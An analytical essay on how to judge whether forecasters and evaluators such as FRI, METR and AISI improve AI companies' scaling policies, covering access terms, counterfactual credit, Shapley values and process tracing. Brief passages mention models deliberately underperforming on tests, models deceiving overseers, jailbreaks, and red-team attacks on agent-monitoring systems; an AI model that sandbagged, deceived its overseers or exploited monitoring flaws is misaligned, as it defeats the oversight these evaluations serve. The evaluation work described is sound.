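# Do forecasting and evaluation organisations improve AI companies' scaling policies?

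## Scaling policies and the organisations that advise on them

A scaling policy is an AI company's published rules for which protections it must have in place when it trains or releases a model, based on what the model can do. Anthropic calls its rules a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and several other companies use the name "frontier safety framework". The first of these policies appeared in 2023. They are voluntary, although California and the European Union now have laws that partly overlap with them.

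Each policy is based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company thinks a model needs stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons or security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it).

AI companies take outside advice on their scaling policies from two kinds of organisation. Forecasting organisations, such as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the Swift Centre, collect and combine people's estimates of how likely events are. Evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), test models or check the tests that companies run themselves. It is hard to tell whether this advice improves the policies, partly because much of it is confidential and partly because nobody can observe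 what the same company would have decided without it.

### One threshold and its safeguards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8, 2026. The company was still working under it that October, when its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded one of the policy's safety goals as complete. One threshold in the policy concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons of these types that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

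For models past this point, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and controls that determine which trusted users may bypass them. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), has testers attack the system, and maintains security controls.

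Alongside its own plan, Anthropic sets out what it thinks every leading developer should do at the same threshold. A developer should "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. It writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the world might end up less safe. Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it alone had a model able to automate AI research and could not yet argue strongly that it had contained the risk. That promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

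Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls, which an outsider could in principle have checked one by one. The current version relies on arguments instead, so somebody has to judge whether they are strong, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what good risk assessment looks like. The change therefore leaves more room for advisers, and for a company to disagree with them.

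OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The Critical threshold became relevant in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

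### Where outside advice can enter

Outside organisations can advise a company when it chooses its thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors and have no financial stake in the company. Outside advisers have no vote, but they may well influence what the two executives propose.

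The threshold for automated AI research shows how much there is to argue about. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Twice the pace means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, the second time because of issues that had "come up in discussion". One was whether a steady pace would count if progress would have slowed badly without AI tools, and Anthropic decided that it would not. METR had published a review of Anthropic's analysis of this risk in May, and that review may have contributed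 to the July revision. Anthropic's changelog does not list who took part in the discussion, so the public record does not show whether the review played a part.

Outside organisations can also contribute when a company measures a model against the threshold. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders assess how well the model handled long autonomous tasks, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, and whether it would deceive its overseers (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). It also gave a panel of subject-matter experts a version that refuses no request, had them try their own biological scenarios, and asked them to score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. Forecasters can estimate how a test score translates into real-world harm, or when the next model will reach the threshold.

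Outsiders can also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Forecasters instead estimate how likely a disaster is with and without a safeguard.

The company itself decides whether to train or release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a deployment needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, with whatever outside feedback they have received by then. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the dangers of its models. Ordinarily, the two executives approve the report before the board receives it. When Anthropic commissions an external review, it sends the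 report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and they then have 30 days to comment publicly. A published review will therefore often come too late to affect the decision it discusses, and an adviser who did affect that decision probably did so through private comments on a draft. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. For now, it has to commission one only if the trust asks, or if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

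### How a forecasting organisation works

A forecasting organisation first recruits a panel. Some members are experts, such as virologists or AI researchers. Others are superforecasters, generalists whose past predictions have proved unusually accurate. The organisation then writes questions, each with a deadline and a definition precise enough that everyone will later agree on the answer. Panel members give a probability and their reasons, and in many designs they read one another's reasons and revise their forecasts.

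Most of the useful forecasting questions for scaling policies are conditional, meaning that they ask how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack within three years at 1.5% if companies release models past the threshold without filters, and at 0.6% if they release them with filters. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is the panel's estimate of how much the filters reduce the risk, and a company can weigh it against their cost. The organisers have to ask the panel to hold everything else fixed, because companies are more likely to adopt filters after seeing signs of danger, and a forecaster who simply imagines a world with filters may be imagining a more dangerous one.

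The organisers must then combine the answers, and their choice of method can change the result considerably. If five forecasters answer 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 30%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 10%. A third method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back into a probability, which gives about 7%. Of these three methods, only the mean would lead a company to add a safeguard if it had resolved to do so at 8%.

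Forecasting organisations rely on foundation grants and fees from clients who commission forecasts. They need much less from a company than evaluators do because a panel of forecasters can work from public information, though a client may share private test results in confidence. Their influence is also harder to trace. FRI claims to have informed companies' scaling decisions, but OpenAI's account of outside assessment has no category for forecasting, and Anthropic's policy gives forecasters no named role. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these documents whether forecasters have influenced either company.

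### How an evaluator works

Evaluators give a model tasks, try to draw out its best performance and compare the results with a threshold or with what people can do. Ordinary access is often not enough. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, so OpenAI has let biosecurity and cybersecurity testers use versions without the usual safety measures. It has also let some evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because this may show that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Even with this access, a model may do poorly only because the testers did not find the right way to prompt it.

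In a review, the evaluator examines the company's own evidence. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations. A review like this can cover work that few outsiders could repeat, but it depends on what the company shares.

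### Who pays, who gets in and who may publish

METR's funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals, AISI and others, and from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, and its *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for risk assessments. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, as money or as credits for using its models, but some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. AISI is a government body funded by taxpayers.

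An evaluator that refuses fees is still not fully independent, because the company decides who gets access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is building. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier adds embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR had begun such an assessment. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures.

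Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look slightly better than it is, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to attest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,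 pledged in September.

Such terms are new, and most of the advice whose effects one might want to trace was given under stricter ones. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and they make the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract confidential. METR also has its own rules. According to *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, only those working on an evaluation know which company is involved, and nobody should comment on a company on the basis of private information. METR also warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside knowledge.

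Accounts differ on how much control the companies want over evaluators' reports. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve full texts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include staff of METR and Apollo, says more generally that companies grant private access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The published record is therefore a filtered sample of the advice, and may omit both findings that embarrassed a company and cases in which an adviser privately changed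 a company's mind.

### Influence, counterfactual impact and improvement

Evidence about advisers has to show whether they had influence, whether they had counterfactual impact, and whether the result was an improvement. METR's three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems can illustrate all three. The findings had influence if they entered Anthropic's decision because staff read, discussed or acted on them. They had counterfactual impact if the outcome differed from what would have happened without METR, which depends on whether Anthropic's own security team would have found and fixed the same holes, and how soon. A fix was an improvement if it lowered the expected harm by enough to justify what it required, including the engineers' time and any other security work they put off to make it.

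## How influence differs from counterfactual impact

If Anthropic fixed the holes that METR found, the fixes would look the same to outsiders whether or not METR had counterfactual impact.

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible course of action. For a company deciding whether to adopt a safeguard, each outcome is 1 if it adopts the safeguard and 0 if it does not. *Y*(1) is the company's decision with the adviser, and *Y*(0) is the decision it would make at the same moment without the adviser. The adviser's counterfactual impact is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which equals 1 if the company adopted the safeguard because of the adviser, 0 if the adviser made no difference, and −1 if the adviser talked the company out of a safeguard it would otherwise have adopted.

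Nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years on the standard treatment but only one year after a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see her live four years but never learn how long she would have lived after the surgery. Van Buuren calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and traces it to earlier statisticians, including Holland (1986) in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

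Medical researchers work around this problem by assigning treatments at random and comparing averages, which gives the average effect across patients but not the effect on an individual such as Joyce. This is much harder with scaling policies because there are only a handful of frontier companies, each makes few major decisions, and the companies that seek advice may differ from the others in ways that also affect what they decide. Even within one firm, there is often nothing to compare against. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a firm's programme for evaluating its AI agents over five months but could not estimate the programme's value, because the firm had evaluated every part of the deployment.

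Counterfactual impact also depends on what "without the adviser" means. Anthropic without one METR report is different from Anthropic if METR had never existed, since some of METR's staff might then have worked on Anthropic's security team. A foundation deciding whether to renew a grant needs a third comparison, between the adviser with the grant and the adviser without it.

### A formula for an adviser's impact

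Since the missing outcome is unobservable, the best anyone can do is to estimate how likely it was. For a single safeguard, the adviser's expected impact is:

impact = (chance of adoption with advice − chance of adoption without it) × chance that the company keeps the policy × harm averted if it does

Suppose a company has a 0.9 chance of adopting a safeguard if an adviser recommends it and a 0.8 chance otherwise. The company also has a 0.5 chance of keeping to its policy when this becomes inconvenient. The adviser's impact is then (0.9 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.05 of the harm that the safeguard would avert. If the safeguard would save 100 lives, the adviser saves five in expectation.

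An adviser who takes credit for every adoption leaves out the 0.8 and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 lives, which is nine times the real impact. This ratio depends only on the two chances of adoption, and it is largest when the company was nearly certain to act anyway. If the unadvised chance were 0.89 instead of 0.8, the adviser would be claiming 90 times its real impact. Advisers are probably most welcome at companies that already agree with them, so we should expect the most impressive lists of accepted recommendations and the largest overstatement there.

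The unadvised chance is also the number with the least evidence. If one reasonable person puts it at 0.7 and another at 0.85, they will estimate the adviser's impact at 10 lives and 2.5 lives respectively. Company staff can say what they had planned to do, but they may misremember or have reasons to flatter an adviser or claim an idea as their own.

The formula assumes that advice has no effect on whether the company keeps its policy. But an adviser who comes back to check on a safeguard may well make the company more likely to keep it. If the adviser raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the impact becomes 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.14 of the harm, almost three times the original figure. If the company would have adopted the same safeguard nine months later anyway, the adviser's impact is limited to the harm averted during those nine months.

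An adviser's impact is negative if the advice is wrong. Suppose an adviser recommends replacing a good filter with a newer one that is easier to get round, and the change would lead to 40 deaths if the company kept it. With the same chances as before, the adviser's impact is 0.1 × 0.5 × (−40), an expected loss of two lives. The loss would be larger if the adviser were more persuasive or the company more obedient. An adviser can also do harm through false reassurance. If testers fail to draw out a model's real abilities and report that it is safe, the chance that the company adopts a needed safeguard might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the safeguard would save 100 lives when kept, and the company had a 0.5 chance of keeping it, the expected loss is 10 lives. So proof that a company followed an adviser's recommendation doesn't show whether the adviser did good or harm.

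### When a forecast can change a decision

Forecasters usually supply a probability and leave the recommendation to the company. A forecast has decision value only if it could change whether the company acts.

A company might face a possible disaster that would cost it 100 units. It can buy a safeguard that eliminates the risk for 8 units, so it should buy if it thinks the risk is above 8%. Its own estimate is 4%. It could commission a panel that has a 20% chance of reporting a risk of 12% and an 80% chance of reporting 2%. The panel's average answer is therefore 4% (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2), the same as the company's own estimate. The two must match, because if the company expected the panel's answer to be higher on average, it should already have raised its estimate.

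If the panel reports 2%, the company does what it would have done anyway. If the panel reports 12%, the company spends 8 units on the safeguard to avoid an expected loss of 12, saving 4. Before the panel reports, the forecast is therefore worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units to the company. Now suppose the panel would instead report either 7%, with probability 0.4, or 2%, with probability 0.6, which also averages 4%. The company would learn something about the risk from either report, but it would never buy the safeguard, so the forecast would be worth nothing for this decision.

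Some measures of the value of information ignore the threshold at which a company would change its decision. *CruxBench* (2026) tests how well AI models come up with cruxes, which are intermediate questions whose answers would change people's beliefs about some later event. It measures the value of information by comparing the belief held just before a crux resolves with the belief held afterwards. This is a sensible way to find informative questions, but a move from 4% to 7% is worthless to the company above because it would not change what the company does. A move from 7% to 9% would, but it is worth only 1 unit, since the company spends 8 to avoid an expected loss of 9. A forecast is most valuable when it shows that a company was about to make a large mistake.

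In the example, the panel leaves the decision unchanged four times out of five, but it is still worth commissioning at any price below 0.8 units. An adviser can therefore be useful even if its last few reports changed nothing, provided they had a real chance of changing something. A company that will keep to its launch date whatever the panel finds gets no decision value from any forecast. The calculation also assumes that the panel is right. If the panel reports 12% when the best estimate is still 4%, the company spends 8 units to avoid an expected loss of 4.

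Evaluators face the same condition. *Reliability of AI Agents* starts from the premise that an evaluation is valuable only if it leads to a repair that would not have happened without it. At the firm in the study, findings arrived every fortnight, but production changed only three times in five months. The paper takes this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though it acknowledges that a firm that bundles its changes into a few releases would show the same pattern. If repairs are the bottleneck, a funder would do better to pay for engineers than for another round of tests.

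### When either adviser would have sufficed

Suppose METR and AISI separately report the same flaw in a model, and either report would have been enough to get the company to fix it. Without METR's report, the company would still have fixed the flaw because of AISI's, so METR's counterfactual impact is zero. By the same reasoning, AISI's is also zero. Yet if neither had reported the flaw, it would have remained. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

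In *Shapley values*, the forecaster Sempere (2019) gives the invention of calculus as an example. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented it, and vice versa, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. Conversely, when two contributors are both indispensable, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole result, so their impacts add up to twice that result.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of METR and AISI joins first adds the whole fix and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. The shares always add up to the total, and contributors who would have made the same difference in every situation get equal shares.

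Each adviser's half of the credit depends on leaving the company off the list of contributors. One could reasonably include the company, because nothing gets fixed unless it acts. The three contributors can then arrive in six possible orders. The company completes the fix in the four orders where at least one adviser arrives before it, so it gets two-thirds of the credit. METR completes the fix only if the company comes first and METR second, so it gets one-sixth. AISI gets one-sixth for the same reason. Sempere reports the same split for an employer with one vacancy and two equally good applicants.

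The result also depends on what counts as one contributor. If an adviser and a company are both indispensable, they get half the credit each. If one organisation recruited the forecasters and another wrote the report, and both were needed along with the company, each of the three gets a third, so the advisers' side gets two-thirds of the credit for the same work. Sempere (2020) accepts in a follow-up post, *Shapley Values II*, that this gives organisations an incentive to split. This is a serious problem for crediting advice on scaling policies, where a single evaluation may involve a government institute, a non-profit, several contractors and two teams inside the company.

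### Which measure a funder should use

Sempere's main argument for the Shapley value is that funders who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do badly as a group. If Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, they can together pay for a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of value, or each pay for a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project fails unless both contribute, so each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 for it, but only 10 for a separate project. If they each maximise counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Each funder's Shapley value is 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so if they maximise that instead, they choose the separate projects.

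The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this works only while both of them are still deciding. Once Bob has irrevocably paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice's money will produce 15 units there and 10 anywhere else. If she simply followed the Shapley value, she would still give elsewhere, and the world would be 5 units worse off. Ord suggested a hybrid that treats other people's settled choices as fixed and divides credit only among those who are still deciding. Sempere, who quotes the objection in his follow-up, replies that this rule rewards people for committing early. Bob could put his money into a project he favours first and rely on Alice to complete it.

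The disagreement goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In one of his cases, retold by Carter in *Dilemmas*, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own while a fifth person takes your place. If you credit yourself with an equal share of the miners, you will stay because 25 lives is more than ten, and the ten will die needlessly. Sempere replies that the Shapley value gives the right answer here because it doesn't simply divide the credit equally. With the inputs he suggests, your value is 28 lives if you leave and 26 if you stay. His reply works for this case, but the calculation requires knowing all five potential rescuers and what each could do, and anyone who knows that can already see that leaving saves 110 lives instead of 100.

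Another version of the dispute concerns the COVID-19 vaccines. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* considers three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If each claims credit only for that case, their claims add up to 37.5% of the value of a vaccine, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. The post argues that funders who reason this way will invest too little and treat other funders as rivals.

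A commenter answered that 12.5% is correct if the other two teams will definitely go ahead. If they are still deciding, the figure is higher and the three teams should talk. The commenter also described a case in which a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. One or two attempts yield an expected net gain of 2, but three yield only 1. Another commenter calculated that each team's Shapley value is a third when all three take part, so teams that go ahead whenever their Shapley value is positive will make one attempt too many.

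I think a funder choosing its next grant would be right to reject the counterfactual measure only if other funders are still deciding, and in that case talking to them is better than using either formula.

 A funder choosing its next grant should ask what the money will change, given what everyone else is likely to do.

Suppose that one evaluator will certainly test a model and has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. A second evaluator, working independently, would also have a 50% chance. Funding the second raises the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw from 50% to 75%, so its counterfactual impact is 25 percentage points. Each evaluator's Shapley value is half of the 75, or 37.5 points. Now suppose that another project costs the same as the second evaluation and would cut the risk of missing the flaw by 30 points. The other project is the better choice, despite the evaluation's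 higher Shapley value, because the first evaluator will test the model regardless and the second would add only 25 points.

The same funder should be careful when judging the evaluators afterwards. If both find the flaw, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although hiring the second may have been a good decision given what anyone knew at the time. A funder who paid only for unique discoveries would give evaluators a reason to hide their findings from one another. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit after a joint success. Sempere came to distinguish such uses, listing coordination, rewards, punishment, incentives and attribution separately, and warned that Shapley values are imperfect for the social ones.

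### Testing a causal claim about one decision

Any of these calculations needs some evidence about what the company would have done otherwise. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to test causal claims about single cases. The investigator takes a claim, such as "the company delayed the release because of the evaluator's report", and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

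Bayes' rule turns the answers into a probability. Suppose an investigator is initially 30% confident that the advice mattered, which is odds of 3 to 7. She then learns that the company postponed the release within days of receiving the report. She thinks this would happen in 40% of cases where the advice mattered and 10% of cases where it did not, so she multiplies the odds by four. This gives 12 to 7, or 63%. If she instead learns that the company publicly thanked the evaluator, and she considers this equally likely either way, she stays at 30%.

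The final figure depends considerably on the starting point. Someone who began at 10% would reach only 31% after hearing about the postponement, while someone who began at 50% would reach 80%. Investigators should therefore publish the ratio as well as the final figure, so that readers can apply it to their own starting point. The ratio is also a judgement, because nobody has a large collection of release decisions with known causes from which to count how often a delay follows a report that made no difference.

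Bennett describes two standard tests in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014). A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to sustain it. For OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, for example, an obvious hoop test is whether the advice arrived before the company made its decision. Smoking-gun evidence might be a dated message in which an executive writes that the launch was going ahead until the evaluator's report came in.

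The tests are rarely absolute in practice, but Bayes' rule can show how strong they are. Suppose the investigator has a 95% chance of finding that the advice arrived in time if it mattered, and a 50% chance if it did not. Passing this hoop test raises her confidence that the advice mattered from 30% to 45%, while failing it lowers her confidence to 4%. For the executive's message, suppose the chances are 20% and 1%. Finding it raises her confidence from 30% to 90%, but failing to find it lowers her confidence only to 26%, because most executives never write such messages even when advice changes their minds. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, failing a smoking-gun test weakens an explanation without eliminating it, and evaluators rarely have the evidence for a doubly definitive test, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others.

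Confidentiality weakens the smoking-gun test further. If only one in ten such messages ever becomes public, an outsider who searches and finds nothing should lower a 30% estimate that advisers changed the decision to just under 30%. The lack of public proof is therefore very weak evidence that they did not change it, and confidentiality is no reason to believe that they did.

Investigators can also mislead themselves by counting the same evidence twice. Two independent pieces of evidence, each four times likelier if the advice mattered, would raise the probability that it mattered from 30% to 87%. But if a newspaper interview and an adviser's annual report both rely on one employee's recollection, they should count roughly as one piece. Writing down the expected evidence in advance helps investigators avoid this mistake. World Bank evaluators break a causal story into steps, ask what traces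 each step might have left, and look for those traces. For advice on a scaling policy, the steps might be that staff received the report, that they raised it at a meeting of the company's safety group, that the group changed its recommendation, and that the chief executive accepted the change. Evidence that any step didn't happen counts against the story, however good the evidence for the other steps.

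Even a successful trace may not establish counterfactual impact. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, part of a toolkit from a development research institute, states that the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Suppose the executive's message is genuine and METR's report did cause the delay, but AISI was about to send the same finding the next morning. The message would prove that METR's advice influenced the company as claimed, but only one day of the delay would be METR's counterfactual impact. To establish impact, an investigator also has to trace what would have happened without the report, by asking what other tests were under way and what the company had planned to do about their results.

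### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis starts from the whole programme instead of a single piece of evidence. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, proposed it for cases where an experiment is impractical. The evaluator sets out how the programme's activities should lead to the results (its theory of change), checks whether those steps took place, and considers what else could have produced the results. If the theory holds up and other influences do not fully explain the results, the evaluator concludes that the programme contributed to them.

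The method relies on a weaker idea of cause. In a later brief that BetterEvaluation summarises, Mayne argues that an intervention made a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that were together sufficient for the result. If an evaluator's report, a worried board member and a recent scandal together led a company to adopt a safeguard, and the board member and the scandal would not have been enough without the report, then the report counts as a contributory cause.

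This fits how companies make decisions better than a search for one decisive adviser does, but it can still make advice look more valuable than it was. A different package might have produced the same result, such as the same board member and scandal plus a report that another evaluator had ready. In that case, the first report was necessary to its own package but made no difference to whether the company adopted the safeguard.

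Contribution analysis and process tracing work well together. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne use the first to lay out the causal story and the second to test its parts. They aim to increase confidence that an intervention had an impact, not to measure it. In *Clearing the fog*, Befani (2016) goes further and argues that estimates of net effect cannot capture the many factors behind a policy change, so evaluators should focus on whether a clearly defined process of change took place.

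Befani is right that a precise estimate of net effect would usually be spurious, but a funder with one grant to give still has to judge roughly how large the effect was. An adviser could have a 90% chance of having contributed to a decision whether its advice reduced the harm by 1% or by 50%, and those effects would justify very different budgets. A confident finding that the adviser contributed something is therefore less useful to the funder than a rough range, with reasons, for the chance that the company would have adopted the policy without the advice.

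### Influence that leaves no decision behind

So far the adviser has influenced an identifiable decision. Researchers who study how governments use evidence call this instrumental use, in which an official reads a finding and acts on it. They usually distinguish it from conceptual use, in which research changes how people understand a problem, and symbolic use, in which people cite research to justify a decision they had already made for other reasons. The distinctions owe much to the American policy scholar Carol Weiss, although *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven meanings of research use.

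Weiss thought conceptual use was especially important. Carrie Conaway, recommending a 1977 article by Weiss, quotes her observation that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case for tracking indicators of AI progress. It argues that the indicators are useful because they give decision-makers a shared vocabulary and a structure for continuing assessment, and that they should not trigger automatic responses.

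Conceptual use could easily matter more than instrumental use. If a forecasting exercise persuades a company to consider novices with AI help as well as trained scientists, it might raise the chance of a good safeguard by two percentage points in each of twenty later decisions. The expected gain would be 0.4 safeguards, compared with 0.1 for the adviser who raised a single chance from 0.8 to 0.9. But the effect on any one decision would be small, and process tracing would probably miss it. Because conceptual influence is hard to detect, it is also easy to claim for an adviser with no other evidence of influence. An adviser who claims it should be able to show that the company now frames its questions differently. For example, the company's policy might include a new threat scenario that appeared first in the adviser's work and that rival advisers were not already proposing.

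Symbolic use tends to leave the clearest public record because its purpose is publicity. Suppose a company would cite an adviser in 90% of cases where the advice mattered and in 80% of cases where it did not. A citation should then raise an investigator's confidence that the advice mattered from 30% to only about 33%. If the company had already made up its mind, the adviser had no impact on the decision, but the citation could still make a weak safeguard look adequate to regulators and customers and so reduce the pressure for a better one. A company can also point to a review still in progress as a reason to postpone a safeguard, in which case the adviser's involvement has delayed protection.

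## What the advisers, their funders and their critics say

In April 2026, forecasters and their critics argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether forecasting had changed any important decisions. The forum is for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Funders from the effective altruism movement have paid for much of the work on forecasting, and both grantmakers and grant recipients took part in the argument.

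Marcus Abramovitch started the argument with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). For about a year he had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. He put the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million, including tens of millions for FRI, and argued that it had produced no tangible gains. He contrasted this with other grants, which he said had freed hens from cages, helped to pass AI legislation and saved about 200,000 people from malaria. He thought that if forecasting had been a long shot, it had failed and funders should stop. He suspected that it survived because it is an enjoyable game that makes people feel productive.

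Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that much of the impact was private. He wrote that FRI "has informed decisions on frontier AI companies' capability scaling policies" and had also advised senior American national security officials. He said companies were very uncertain about how much AI increases the risk of biological attacks and which safeguards they needed. FRI had worked with the relevant organisations on such questions, sometimes in "focused partnerships". He believed this work had affected important decisions, but he could not share many of the details.

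Rosenberg also thought that Abramovitch was comparing FRI with the wrong things. He would compare it with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, or with think tanks such as GovAI, whose benefits are also spread thinly across many readers. This is a fair point, and it explains why evidence would be scarce even if FRI were useful, but it gives no reason to think that FRI is useful.

James Newport, who runs the Swift Centre, said that his organisation had also worked with frontier AI companies to inform their decisions. He could not give specifics either, but hinted that the work resembled testing models for dangerous behaviour. His forum profile, under the name JamesN, mentions projects with Google DeepMind, but it is unclear whether they had anything to do with DeepMind's scaling policy. Neither organisation made a more specific public claim about an AI company in the exchange.

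Newport also corrected Abramovitch's claim that the Swift Centre had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Newport said that it had not, and that most of its earnings came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. Abramovitch accepted this and explained that he had added up figures from a funder's spreadsheets. However, the forum's reference page, *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*, lists $2 million from the Future Fund as of July 2022. The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November, so the centre may not have received or kept the whole sum. Neither account explains the discrepancy.

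### What the claims of influence establish

Rosenberg stated as fact that FRI had informed companies' decisions, but said only that he believed it had affected them. The first claim is about influence, and the second is closer to one about counterfactual impact. He gave no public evidence that any resulting change was an improvement.

Both organisations have probably worked with AI companies, as they say. The companies would know if this were false, so inventing a client would be very risky. The organisations' belief that their work mattered is much weaker evidence that it did. Suppose the head of an advisory organisation would claim to have affected decisions in 95% of cases where it had, and in 70% of cases where it had not, because its staff sincerely overrate their work. A reader who was 30% confident that the organisation had affected decisions should then be only about 37% confident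 after hearing the claim.

Abramovitch made a similar point when he told Rosenberg that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Rosenberg had declared his interest at the start. Abramovitch noted that he was arguing against his own interest, since he would gain status if people came to see forecasting as useful. That is a reason to think him sincere, but he knew no more about FRI's private work than other outsiders.

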